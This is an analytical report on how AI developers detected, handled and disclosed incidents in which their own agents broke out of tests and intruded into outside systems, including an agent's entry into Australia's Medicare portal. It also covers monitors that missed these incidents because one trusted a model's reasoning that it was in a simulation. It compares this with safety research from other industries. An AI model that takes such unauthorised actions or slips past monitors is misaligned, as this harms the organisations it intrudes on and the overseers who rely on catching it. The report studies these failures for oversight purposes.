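When Anthropic found its three intrusions, the earliest was between 85 and 114 days old, depending on when in April it happened. Nobody had seen an alert and had to decide how to respond, so the delay can't show whether a single commander would have acted faster than a committee. It does show that no monitoring system had raised an alarm that anyone acted on, so even an excellent command structure would not have shortened the delay.

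The length of the delay is also misleading, because in a retrospective search it is just the time between the event and the search. The same search on 24 July would have given a delay of four days for an intrusion on 20 July and about six months for one in January. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI all ran their searches after the Hugging Face intrusion, so ranking them by detection time would mostly rank them by when their incidents occurred.

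Command matters when someone has to order the search and when someone has to decide what to do with the results. Anthropic did both quickly. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the first day of the search, when it had found signs of internet access but had not yet identified all the intrusions. This is consistent with clear authority to stop tests, but stopping a test of an unreleased model is much less disruptive than withdrawing a product, so the decision may not have needed anyone very senior.

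### From discovery to notice

Anthropic contacted the affected organisations three days after identifying the incidents and told the public three days after that. OpenAI took 29 days to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. Both companies already knew what they had found, so these notification delays are better evidence of how they make decisions than the detection delays are.

The breach happened early on 19 June, when an internal OpenAI agent that the company had asked to research medical spending got into the portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no sign that the agent had accessed patients' records. The public learned of the breach 97 days later, when the government announced it. OpenAI's security team documented the breach after 54 days, OpenAI sent a notice 29 days after that, and the government's announcement followed 14 days later. Sending the notice as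 soon as the team documented the breach would have cut the total delay by less than a third.

OpenAI attributed the 29 days to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. It later dropped that defence and, in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), apologised for how it had handled its response. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had learnt it was "better to inform, even with partial information". Kwon promised immediate notice in future and a review of agents' tests back to November 2025.

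The notice was an email about a "security vulnerability", sent at 2:42 am to a public address for reporting security flaws. Staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, first saw it almost 36 hours later in a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learned of it nine days after the email arrived.

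A written procedure may have contributed to this. OpenAI's policy on reporting flaws in other organisations' software is generally to use the recipient's own reporting channel. That suits a researcher who has spotted a flaw, but is much less suitable when the sender's own agent has already exploited it. As far as the published correspondence shows, OpenAI has not given this as the reason. If it was, the failure was that staff correctly followed a rule that was wrong for the event, not that they had no rule. Australia was also responsible for part of the delay, because the agency checked its security inbox only once a day.

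In September, Anthropic explained that it had relied on AI agents for its first search because it wanted to disclose quickly, and that they had missed a set of records that included the fourth intrusion. The company then searched about 481 million records, had its model Claude review the 9.2 million that an initial scan had flagged, and found nothing else as serious. It also withdrew part of its July explanation, in which it had called the incidents closer to operational failures than to alignment failures. It now judged that the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way about whether their surroundings were real.

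The early notice was still reasonable despite those corrections, since a developer can tell victims what it knows while it keeps investigating. Two victims could start repairing their systems three days after Anthropic identified the incidents, even though a theory about the model's reasoning was wrong. The organisation in the fourth case had to wait until August or September, but it would have waited at least as long if Anthropic had delayed all its notices until it finished the larger search.

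In one case at OpenAI, detection worked but the decision that followed failed, although the case concerned a user's conduct rather than a model acting outside its limits. OpenAI's systems flagged a ChatGPT user, and the company banned the account in June 2025 but did not tell the police. The user later carried out a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised in April 2026, and OpenAI has since lowered its threshold for reporting, according to The Next Web (2026). Better monitoring of the first account would not have helped, because the obstacle was the threshold for telling the police. Detection did fail for the user's second account, which OpenAI told a Canadian minister it discovered only after the user's name became public.

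### Monitoring at Anthropic

Anthropic admits that it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of test records, after the fact, although it watched some high-risk tests in real time. In a separate system that checks training tasks for flaws, human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives. OpenAI's on-call staff made a similar error of judgement on 27 June when they advised letting a run continue.

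Anthropic has since added monitors that alert a person and block the attempt when a model tries to leave its test environment. When it ran these over records of the three July incidents, they caught the behaviour reliably. Another new monitor, which reads the model's reasoning afterwards, missed the most serious incident because the model had repeatedly reasoned that it was in a simulation and the monitor treated this as true. A monitor that relies on a model's account of its own situation can repeat the model's mistake, so a developer needs at least one that checks only actions and network traffic.

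In its October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR, an outside reviewer, assessed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

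This is probably the best outside evidence on any developer's monitoring, because METR saw material that the scoring groups did not. It is consistent with what happened when one of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. The tip went undetected for 72 days, during the same months in which the company was searching its records for intrusions. But METR assessed only Anthropic, so its review can't show that Anthropic monitors its models less well than Google or Meta does.

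### A ledger of 59 incidents

IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports on a larger sample, collected by the security company Manifold Security. By 30 October, Manifold had listed 59 publicly reported incidents, from July 2025 to September 2026, in which an AI agent took harmful actions that its operator did not intend. The median time from the first action to disclosure was 70 days. Companies fully disclosed the root cause in 24 per cent of cases and the exact model and version in 12 per cent.

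Manifold sells security for AI agents, so it benefits commercially from alarming figures. Its scope to exaggerate the median is limited because anyone can check disclosure dates. The 24 per cent figure calls for more caution because whether a root cause is "fully" disclosed is a matter of judgement.

A bigger problem is that an incident enters the ledger only after someone makes it public. Suppose companies had kept another 41 incidents secret, in addition to the 59 published. If we count those 41 as slower than any published case, the median delay for all 100 would be longer than 85 per cent of the published delays. If secret incidents outnumbered published ones, the median incident would have no disclosure date.

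Recent incidents bias the figure in the same direction. The list closed on 30 October, so it could include an incident that began on 1 September only if the operator disclosed it within 59 days. The list omits any September incidents disclosed after that date.

Other factors push the median up. Like Perez's collection of incidents, the ledger probably omits incidents that developers stopped quickly enough to prevent harm. The searches of mid-2026 also uncovered a batch of old incidents at once. The 70-day median therefore fairly describes what the public has experienced, but it is a poor estimate of how long developers usually take. It also combines the time to find an incident with the time spent deciding whether to publish it.

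### OpenAI's targets for disclosure

After the wiki incident, OpenAI set itself deadlines. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which OpenAI published on 16 September 2026, lets any employee flag a case for review. Investigators then put the case on one of three tracks. The targets are six business days for cases ready to disclose and 12 for those needing a minor investigation, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Larger investigations have no fixed timetable.

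The most serious incidents are likely to go on that last track, because it covers cases that may require OpenAI to notify somebody outside the company. The framework would probably set no deadline for making a second Medicare breach public. Disclosure would depend on Kwon's separate promise to inform affected parties immediately, which does not cover informing the public.

OpenAI published six cases with the framework. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* gives discovery dates from 25 May to 9 August, so the cases had waited 38 to 114 days for publication. They predate the targets, so they can't count as failures to meet them. By 16 October, *Fortune* reported, OpenAI had published 19 cases, most of them from May or June. OpenAI was publishing faster, but clearing a backlog does not test a six-day target. To test it, outsiders would need to know when an employee flagged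 each new case, which track it went on and when it was published. If the first two details are not public, a company could also meet the target by waiting to label a case "ready".

### Comparing the developers

The Medicare breach became public after 97 days, the earliest of Anthropic's three incidents after 91 to 120 days, and Google's after about 120 days. These times are similar even though Google's parent company has many times the staff of the other two developers. This is weak evidence that size makes no difference, because some of the similarity comes from the timing of the searches. Anthropic's experience does show that extra staff do not help if they are working on something else. In the spring of 2026 it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and it now says that this work overlooked the tests in which the intrusions happened.

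All of these developers had written procedures, so those do not distinguish the faster ones from the slower ones either. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 has sections on detecting, responding to and externally reporting incidents. A month later, its agent entered the Medicare portal, and the notice did not come until September. The law does little to explain the timing because, according to Fischer and Presta, no breakout so far has clearly met the definition in the American state laws.

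Command is the hardest factor to compare because none of the accounts names the person who decided when to notify a victim. OpenAI notified Hugging Face the same day but took 29 days in the Australian case, with much the same company structure. Anthropic took three days, which might reflect clearer authority there, but the difference within OpenAI is as large as the difference between the companies. Hugging Face was already investigating, whereas nobody in Australia was asking questions. OpenAI's review also covered billions of runs, compared with Anthropic's 141,006, and so may have produced many more candidates to check.

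Differences in openness also distort the comparison. Anthropic has the most rows in the table, partly because it searched hard and published what it found, while Meta has one row with hardly any dates. Anthropic has also agreed to let METR investigate its four intrusions for at least eight weeks, with access to employees, whereas the investigators at OpenAI had six days.

Across companies, detection time varied with the type of incident. Within three days, OpenAI noticed a fault in a product used by millions of people, but it took weeks or months to notice agents misbehaving in tests whose records nobody was reading. A fair test of organisational factors would compare similar incidents, such as intrusions into outside systems, and measure the time between discovering an incident and giving notice of it. So far, only OpenAI and Anthropic have given enough dates for this comparison.

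## Ownership, profit and competition in other industries

AI developers have disclosed too few incidents to show whether ownership, profit or competition affects how they handle incidents. Airlines, mines, factories and nuclear plants have much longer accident records, and economists have compared those records with the companies' finances. Most of this research measures how often accidents happen. Surveys of disaster planning add some evidence on readiness, and research on product recalls is the nearest thing to evidence on how companies respond.

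### How commercial structure can affect safety

| Channel | When it favours safety | When it works against safety |
|---|---|---|
| Money available | The company can pay for training, maintenance and night cover | The company is short of money and puts these off |
| Cost of stopping work | An accident would halt production for a long time | Precautions themselves halt production |
| Short-term targets | The targets include safety | Managers cut spending that only pays off later |
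| Liability and insurance | The company pays for the harm it does | Limited liability caps what the owners can lose |
| Reputation | Customers can see which companies are safe | Customers can't tell, or the company can hide its accidents |
| Owners' power | Owners expect to gain from a good safety record | Owners overrule safety staff to save money |

High profits can push in both directions. A profitable company can afford more people to watch for trouble, but it also loses more when they stop the work. Charles, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety*, set this out in a model of a mine that chooses its output *q* and its safety equipment *E* to maximise

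*pq* − *κA* − *RE*.

*p* is the price of the metal, *A* is the number of accidents, *κ* is what each accident costs the mine, and *R* is what the mine pays for each unit of equipment. When the metal price rises, the mine digs more and spends less time on training, so accidents increase. But the mine's finances also improve, so it can buy equipment more cheaply and buys more of it, which reduces accidents. In the model, either effect could be larger. If the mine gets extra cash while the metal price stays the same, only the second effect applies, and the mine should become safer.

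### When money is short

Cohn and Wardlaw (2016), in *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety*, matched injury records from American workplaces with their parent companies' accounts for 2002 to 2009. When a company's ratio of debt to assets was one standard deviation higher, its workplaces had about 5.6 per cent more injuries the following year. Injuries were related to past debt but not to later debt, which makes it less likely that injuries caused the borrowing.

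Companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but the link disappeared when the researchers compared each workplace with itself over time. They then looked at three events that changed some companies' cash flow for reasons largely unrelated to safety: a 2004 tax holiday on foreign profits, the financial crisis, and large swings in the oil price. Together, the results suggested that a one standard deviation increase in cash flow would reduce injuries by roughly 8 to 12 per cent.

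Safety spending is easy to cut because its benefits come slowly and are hard to measure. In 2005 an explosion at BP's Texas City refinery killed 15 people. Cohn and Wardlaw note that the US Chemical Safety Board partly blamed a decision, made under pressure to cut costs, not to replace a worn valve. An AI developer that dropped its night rota would also save money immediately, and might not need an engineer at night for years.

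An earlier study by Filer and Golbe found that companies with more debt had fewer safety violations. Cohn and Wardlaw point out that its sample was small and that it counted violations found by inspectors, not injuries. A company can cut its training budget without breaking any rule. Another possibility is that debt forces managers to be more disciplined, which would make work safer. But if Cohn and Wardlaw are right, an audit that only checks an AI developer's compliance with its own framework could miss the effects of a budget cut.

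Profit and safety are similarly linked among airlines. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) compared the accidents of 35 large American airlines in each year from 1957 to 1986 with their operating margins the year before. Operating margin is profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue. A margin one standard deviation higher (7.6 percentage points) was associated with 7.4 per cent fewer accidents, or about 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42.

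That estimate narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but it became larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline with its own long-run average. This makes it less likely that the link between profits and safety arose only because some airlines had good managers who produced both.

Among the smaller airlines, each extra percentage point of margin went with 2 to 3 per cent fewer accidents, while the largest airlines showed no clear link. The contrast was sharper for incidents, meaning hazards that did not end in an accident. In data on 26 airlines from 1981 to 1986, an extra point of margin went with 4 to 8 per cent fewer reported incidents at the smaller airlines but slightly more at the largest. Incident reports are a less reliable measure than accidents, because a careful airline may report more of its incidents.

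### When stopping is expensive

Charles and colleagues tested their model on American metal mines from 1983 to 2015, using the prices of 16 metals. World markets set these prices, so an accident at one mine could not have changed them. A 1 per cent rise in a metal's price led to 0.15 per cent more injuries per full-time worker at the mines that produced it, and 0.13 per cent more violations of safety rules. A 20 per cent rise would mean nearly 3 per cent more injuries. Violations that inspectors blamed on negligence or wilful conduct also rose, which suggests that managers paid less attention to safety and that tired or hurried workers were not the whole explanation.

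Many of the mines belonged to companies that also mined other metals. When the price of one of those other metals rose, injuries at the mine fell. The parent company had more cash to share, but an hour of production at the mine was worth no more than before. This result fits the model and helps reconcile the findings on mines with those on airlines. At an AI developer, a surge in customers would be like a rise in the price of the mine's own metal, and a new round of investment would be more like extra cash from the parent company.

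From the late 1990s, American utilities, which had been able to recover their costs through regulated prices, sold about half of the country's nuclear reactors to companies whose revenue depended on electricity market prices. Critics feared that the new owners would cut corners on safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) found no evidence that safety deteriorated at these reactors, compared with reactors that utilities had kept. The comparison removes any nationwide trend in safety.

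Safety at the sold reactors did not get worse and may have improved, even though they generated considerably more electricity after the sales, which one might expect to cause more accidents. The indicators included unplanned power changes, fires, serious enforcement actions and workers' radiation exposure. Hausman warns that the estimates are imprecise because such events are rare, and that nobody can directly measure the risk of a catastrophe.

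Hausman's explanation is that a reactor earns a large profit whenever it runs, so its owner has a strong reason to avoid anything that could cause a long shutdown. In the mines, high prices had the opposite effect, possibly because the two industries differ in how long an accident stops production compared with how long prevention does.

Suppose a safety check stops production for *h* hours. Skipping it brings a probability *s* of an accident that would stop production for *D* hours and cost the company another *L* in repairs and compensation. If production earns *r* an hour, the check saves the company money on average when

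*rh* < *s*(*rD* + *L*).

If lost production is the only cost, *L* is zero and *r* cancels out, so the company's earnings make no difference. A one-hour check against a 1 in 1,000 risk is then worthwhile if the accident would stop production for more than 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. A regulator that can keep a reactor closed for months makes such checks worthwhile. If accidents cause only short stoppages, *L* has to justify the check, and the more production earns, the larger *L* has to be.

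OpenAI restarted its cybersecurity tests two days after it found that agents had taken over an internal service in July 2026. If such an incident stopped testing for about 48 hours, a one-hour pause would save time overall only if it reduced the chance of an incident by at least 2 percentage points. The harm to Hugging Face would count in this calculation only to the extent that OpenAI had to pay for it.

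### Targets, lenders and owners

Investors can put pressure on a company even when it has plenty of money. Analysts forecast companies' quarterly earnings, and a company's share price can fall sharply if it misses a forecast. eBay's fell by 22 per cent after a miss of one cent. In *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, Caskey and Ozel (2017) studied companies that met their forecasts or beat them by no more than two cents, since these were the most likely to have strained to meet them. The study covered 868 companies and more than 35,000 yearly workplace records from 2002 to 2011.

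These companies had injury rates about 12 per cent higher than others, according to the researchers' summary, CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (2017). Their injury rates were higher where employees produced more and where the company had cut discretionary spending, which is consistent with both rushed work and cuts to safety spending. The comparison may understate the effect of pressure, because the other companies included some that strained to meet their forecasts but missed them.

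Brigham Young University describes a study of 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007, which found that accidents were most likely when an airline's profits were close to its target. Each 10 per cent deviation from the target, up or down, was associated with a 7 per cent lower likelihood of an accident. This partly conflicts with Rose's finding, since an airline far below its target should also have less money for safety. Managers may take the most risks when a small saving could decide whether the airline hits its target.

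More attention from investors can also accompany better safety. *Does Analyst Coverage Affect Workplace Safety?* (2021) found lower injury rates at companies that more analysts followed, especially where internal governance was weak or few workers belonged to unions. Managers also discussed safety more often on earnings calls when more analysts were present. This result is compatible with Caskey and Ozel's, which concerns how close a company is to a target rather than how many analysts follow it. An analyst's questions about injuries can make a company safer, even if the company is also tempted to save money on safety to meet that analyst's forecast.

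Lenders can gain influence over a company when it breaks a covenant, a condition attached to a loan. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) found that workplace safety got worse after such breaches and attributed this to lenders' pressure to cut costs. A company that breaks a covenant may already be in trouble, which could also harm safety.

Buyouts by private-equity firms had the opposite result. UCLA Anderson Review's *Unearthing the Negative Consequences of Managing to Quarterly Earnings* reports that injury records improved in the two years after such firms took public companies private. The companies no longer had quarterly forecasts to meet, and their new owners may have wanted a clean safety record to show the next buyer. Buyouts usually add debt, and from Cohn and Wardlaw's results we would expect more debt to raise injuries, so the change in owners' priorities may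 have outweighed that effect.

These studies contain only indirect evidence of what owners did, inferred from the accidents that followed. None includes an observed case of an owner overruling a safety manager.

### Public, private and nonprofit organisations

Comparisons between types of owner mostly concern preparation for natural disasters. Sadiq and Tyler used a 2014 survey of American employees, 388 in public organisations and 1,246 in private companies. The answers indicated that the public organisations were better prepared. Sadiq and Tyler had predicted the opposite, because earlier research suggested that public employees identify less with their employers.

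| Measure taken by the employer | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|
| First-aid kit or extra medical supplies | 93% | 89% |
| Disaster training for employees | 82% | 61% |
| Written information on where to meet after a disaster | 73% | 55% |

After allowing for size, industry, past disasters and other differences, the gap was 14 percentage points for training and about 11 for written information. The difference in medical supplies was no longer significant. This analysis left out people who answered "don't know".

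An earlier study by Chikoto, Sadiq and Fordyce (2013) found that public and nonprofit organisations in Memphis had taken more measures than private ones, according to Indiana University's (2023) summary. The 227 organisations appear to be those in the 2006 survey that also linked size with preparedness. That survey sought organisations that were involved in disaster risk or that a major disaster would seriously affect (Sadiq, 2010, *Digging through Disaster Rubble in Search of the Determinants of Organizational Mitigation*). Emergency planning may therefore have been part of some public organisations' job, which would widen the gap for reasons unrelated to ownership.

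Tyler, Sadiq and Chikoto-Schultz (2019), in *Variations in Employees' Perceptions of Organizational Disaster Preparedness*, compared public, private and nonprofit organisations using answers from 1,960 employees. The three types differed both in the kinds of measures they took and in what led them to act. A rule or subsidy that works for one type may therefore do little for another.

Public organisations may prepare more because they answer to politicians and don't have to justify the spending to shareholders. But none of these surveys measured response times. Staff at Services Australia, a public agency, took almost 36 hours to see OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach.

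The surveys also ask about fairly general precautions. An AI developer could have a first-aid kit and an agreed meeting place and still be unable to stop a training run. *Mitigating and Preparing for Disasters at The Organizational Level* (Sadiq, Dougherty and colleagues, 2025), a global review, found that three-quarters of studies did not specify a type of hazard.

### How long companies take to recall a product

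The US government defines a recall as a step that a company or public authority takes to keep an unsafe product from harming people. A company that has discovered a dangerous defect is in much the same position as an AI developer that has discovered an intrusion by its own agents. Both know something that the people at risk do not, and telling them will be expensive.

Companies that make medical products take an average of about 90 days to start a recall after learning of a defect, a researcher named Mills told Carrier Management (2022). Outsiders can calculate this because the Food and Drug Administration requires each company to report when it learned of the defect. The agency responsible for most consumer products does not collect that date, and Mills thinks some consumer companies take longer than 90 days.

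By comparison, OpenAI took 29 days to notify Australia, and Anthropic took three days to notify the organisations it could reach. A recall may involve tracing and replacing thousands of devices, whereas a developer can email a warning on the day it finds the problem, so the difference doesn't mean that AI developers are more responsible.

A study of toy recalls, reported by strategy+business, found that toy companies started more than half of the recalls but took much longer to announce them than retailers or distributors did. Retailers are closer to customers, so they may hear complaints earlier. They also have less to lose from announcing a design flaw, since a toy company has to admit its own mistake and may reveal details of the design to competitors. Similarly, outside researchers disclosed the German wiki incident after OpenAI's leaders had reportedly known about it for weeks.

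*Before It's Too Late* (2021) found in a theoretical model that not every company has a reason to delay a recall. The decision depends on how much outside pressure harms the company and on how its profit margin compares with the cost of the recall. Chris Parker, a business professor quoted by Buie-Moltz, similarly argues that AI companies need a reason to disclose defects that outsiders can't see, and credible consequences if they don't. The analogy has limits, because a carmaker can usually identify and replace a faulty part, while an AI model may behave differently with each set of instructions.

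It is harder to tell whether ownership or profit affects how quickly companies recall products. A research review by Astvansh, Antia and Tellis (2024) lists several interpretations of a recall, including poor quality, social responsibility and short-sighted management. A company with many prompt recalls could be careless in production, conscientious afterwards, or both. The researchers interviewed by Carrier Management recommend that boards have a permanent committee for product quality and recalls. Such committees are common at car, drug and medical device companies but rare at consumer product companies. The recommendation is plausible, but it isn't evidence that these committees make recalls faster.

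### Inspectors, insurers and unions

Many of these industries have outside checks that AI developers mostly lack, and some of the results depend on those checks. The clearest example is Hausman's nuclear result, which she says relies on a strong regulator that can shut down unsafe plants and might not hold if safety rules became less strict. Limited liability means that a plant's owner would not pay the full cost of a catastrophe, and an owner about to close a plant might skip repairs because it has few future profits to protect. In the United States, the proposed AI Kill Switch Act would give federal officials emergency authority to intervene at AI developers, but Congress has not passed it.

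Routine inspections can also greatly reduce injuries. *The Effect of Workplace Inspections on Worker Safety* compared workplaces on either side of a cutoff at which the chance of a planned government inspection jumped by about 23 percentage points. These workplaces should otherwise be similar. An inspection led to about 20 per cent fewer injuries serious enough to disrupt someone's work. In AI, the closest equivalent to these inspectors is the auditors that six companies have agreed to hire, but the companies will choose and pay the auditors.

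Pressure to meet earnings forecasts did less damage where unions, insurers or government agencies gave companies more reason to prevent injuries. Among companies that had only just met their forecasts, injury rates were more than 6 per cent lower at workplaces with a large union presence and 4.8 per cent lower in states where companies paid high premiums for workers' injury insurance, according to UCLA Anderson Review. Those premiums depend partly on each workplace's safety record, so a company pays for its accidents even if nobody sues. Companies that relied more on government contracts also had lower injury rates, because agencies can turn away bidders with poor safety records. Governments could check AI developers' safety in the same way, without a new regulator, by asking bidders for their incident records.

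Inspection may also explain why profit had no clear effect on accidents at the largest airlines. Rose suggests that the Federal Aviation Administration may have watched them more closely, leaving them less freedom to cut safety spending in a bad year. If so, even a very large AI developer may behave more like a smaller airline, because no inspector limits what it can cut. Rose also suggests that the largest airlines could raise money more easily when profits fell. If that is the reason, a large AI developer's safety spending would be protected for as long as investors were willing to fund its losses.

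## How AI developers' commercial structure affects readiness

The mines, airlines and factories in those studies mostly had conventional owners, but some AI developers do not. OpenAI answers to a nonprofit foundation, and an independent trust chooses most of Anthropic's directors, because their founders expected profit and safety to conflict at times. Whether such arrangements help in an incident depends on how quickly anyone can use them and how much the company loses by stopping.

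### Who can stop a model

The table shows formal authority as of December 2026. Developers have described most of this authority only in relation to launches. In the last four rows, the final column is mostly inferred from who controls the company.

| Developer | Who controls it | Who can stop a model | Who could overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which appoints the company's directors | The company's leaders; a safety committee of the Foundation's board can also halt a release | The board can reverse the leaders' decisions |
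| Anthropic | Seven co-founders, with 50.1% of general votes; a trust elects most of the board | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together, under its 2025 policy | The board |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet, whose two founders hold most of the votes | Executives; it is unclear whether any independent body can | Alphabet's chief executive and board |
| xAI | SpaceX, which Elon Musk controls | Unclear below Musk | Musk |
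| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, who holds most of the votes | Executives | Zuckerberg |
| Z.ai | Shareholders; its shares trade in Hong Kong | Unclear | Its management; Chinese regulators can also order a service to stop |

OpenAI agreed its arrangement with the attorneys general of California and Delaware in October 2025, when it restructured its for-profit business. The Foundation's safety committee can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. Fortune (2026) quoted a critic who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to change the agreement if its structure made it hard to list on the stock market at a reasonable price. OpenAI has since postponed its listing until 2027, so nobody can test that prediction yet. The committee's clearest power is over releases, but a dangerous training run or internal test may never lead to one.

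Anthropic, which listed on 19 November 2026, has five classes of shares. The members of its Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial interest in the company, and the trust's single share lets it elect and remove most of the board. The founders hold another single share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, and each continuing founder has one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the trust can't dismiss the chief executive, Dario Amodei, directly and would have to choose directors willing to do so.

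That is far too slow to help the engineer at 2:40 in the morning. The trust could help more beforehand, by electing directors who insist on night cover and drills. Anthropic's board has a safety and risk committee. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that its members are Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. Narasimhan's experience may be useful, since drug companies have to decide quickly whether to recall a product.

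The independence of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust has limits. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 critique, noted that a supermajority of stockholders could amend the trust's powers. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi Mowshowitz concluded from the company's 2026 securities filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Ordinary shareholders can't, which protects the company from impatient investors, but the people who run Anthropic could still weaken the body that is supposed to check them.

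Formal power can also fail in practice. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying it had lost confidence in him. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* describes how Microsoft, venture capitalists and employees with valuable equity then pressured the board. Altman returned within five days, and two of the directors who had dismissed him resigned. This is the clearest documented case of investors and staff reversing a decision by an AI developer's board, although the dispute was not about how to handle a safety incident. A committee might meet similar resistance if it ordered OpenAI to withdraw its most popular model, though an engineer who paused one test run probably would not.

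Musk and Zuckerberg have fewer people to persuade. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*, SpaceX's listing in June concentrated power with Musk. For years, Meta resisted shareholders who raised children's safety at its annual meetings, and in August 2026 it agreed to pay up to $18 billion to resolve the matter. Concentrated control could make an emergency stop very fast if staff can reach and convince the person in charge. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI, so it is unclear which staff would argue for a stop there.

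### When stopping pays

Suppose a developer sees signs that a training run has reached an outside system. Stopping the run would cost the developer $2 million and prevent all further harm. A real incident that nobody detected would do $500 million of harm. A developer that had to pay for all of that harm should stop the run when the chance of a real incident exceeds 2/500, or 0.4 per cent.

If an incident would cause $500 million of harm and stopping the run costs $2 million, a company that bears only a fifth of the harm stands to lose $100 million. Stopping saves it money only if the chance of an incident exceeds 2 per cent. At a chance of 1 per cent, the expected harm is $5 million, which is more than the cost of stopping. But the company's share is only $1 million, so it saves money by letting the run continue.

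More generally, stopping pays when the chance of a real incident exceeds

*C* / (*sH* + *L*),

where *C* is the cost of stopping, *H* is the harm, *s* is the share of it that the company has to pay for, and *L* is whatever else the company expects to lose, such as customers. The table changes one thing at a time.

| Situation | Cost of stopping | Company's expected loss from an incident | Company stops above |
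|---|---|---|---|
| It pays for a fifth of the harm | $2 million | $100 million | 2% |
| Courts make it pay for half | $2 million | $250 million | 0.8% |
| It pays for a fifth, and customers worth $300 million leave | $2 million | $400 million | 0.5% |
| It pays for a fifth, and stopping also delays a launch that investors expect | $10 million | $100 million | 10% |
| It pays for a fifth, and its shares are likely to fall | $2 million | $750 million | 0.27% |

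The last two rows both include a stock listing, but its effects are opposite. The company in the final row is the size of Anthropic, which was worth $1.3 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). A 0.1 per cent fall in its value would cost shareholders $1.3 billion. If there is an even chance that the incident becomes public, the expected loss from that fall is $650 million, on top of the $100 million. The company then has reason to be even more cautious than one that pays for all the harm.

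On the same figures, a listed developer also has a financial reason to keep quiet after an incident. If admitting the incident costs shareholders $1.3 billion and being caught hiding it costs them $2 billion, silence is cheaper on average unless the chance of exposure is above 65 per cent. A listing could therefore make a developer quicker to stop a model but slower to tell anyone why. American listed companies must report a material cybersecurity incident within four business days of judging it material, but the rule concerns a company's own systems and data, so it may not cover an agent that breaks into somebody else's.

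The numbers are invented, but Anthropic's filing contains several of the same elements. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* reports the company's warning that a serious incident at any developer could damage the whole industry's reputation. Part of the harm from one developer's carelessness would then fall on its rivals. Chakravorti (2026) complained in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the filing has little about the risks to everyone else. This is unsurprising, because a prospectus exists to warn investors. But the company will take harm to others into account only if somebody makes it pay for that harm or if its leaders care about it for other reasons.

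Amodei promised on the day of Anthropic's listing that the company would not bend to business or political pressure. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' interests against the public good. This legally allows its directors to stop a model below the 2 per cent threshold, but does not require them to.

### Release pressure and the chain of command

Halting a product affects product leaders most directly, so it matters whether the person directing an incident response depends on them. Former and current OpenAI staff have described pressure to release models quickly. In May 2024, Jan Leike, a senior safety researcher there, resigned and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Leike soon joined Anthropic, a competitor, but *TIME* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged the criticism and said there was much more to do.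 That July, *The Washington Post* reported that employees had felt pressed to finish safety tests of GPT-4o in about a week to meet a launch date. OpenAI said it had not cut corners but accepted that the launch had been stressful for staff.

Anthropic also faces commercial pressure. The State of AI, a website, cites Coxon, a former employee who joined the company for its safety reputation and later resigned. Coxon described the safety work there as sincere but hard to protect when competitors are moving ahead.

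These accounts all concern work before a launch, and none describes a product manager objecting when an engineer wanted to stop a runaway model. That engineer could plausibly face the same pressure. Her own threshold for stopping the model might also be much higher than the company's. If her manager will blame her for a needless $2 million pause, but nobody will blame her for assuming that another alert was false, she will want far stronger evidence than a 2 per cent chance.

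The dispute over OpenAI's Preparedness team is more directly about who is in charge. The team assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. In August 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July, weeks after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Constantin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI preparedness team* that the company described the change as streamlining before a stock listing. Senior staff in existing teams took over biological and cyber risks, and apparently nobody lost a job.

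OpenAI replied on 18 August that it had not disbanded the team. Its spokesperson said the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. The *Financial Times* did not withdraw its report. In both accounts, different people are responsible for different risks, but the accounts differ on whether a team still exists. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) adds that Johannes Heidecke, a safety leader, and several other senior people had recently left.

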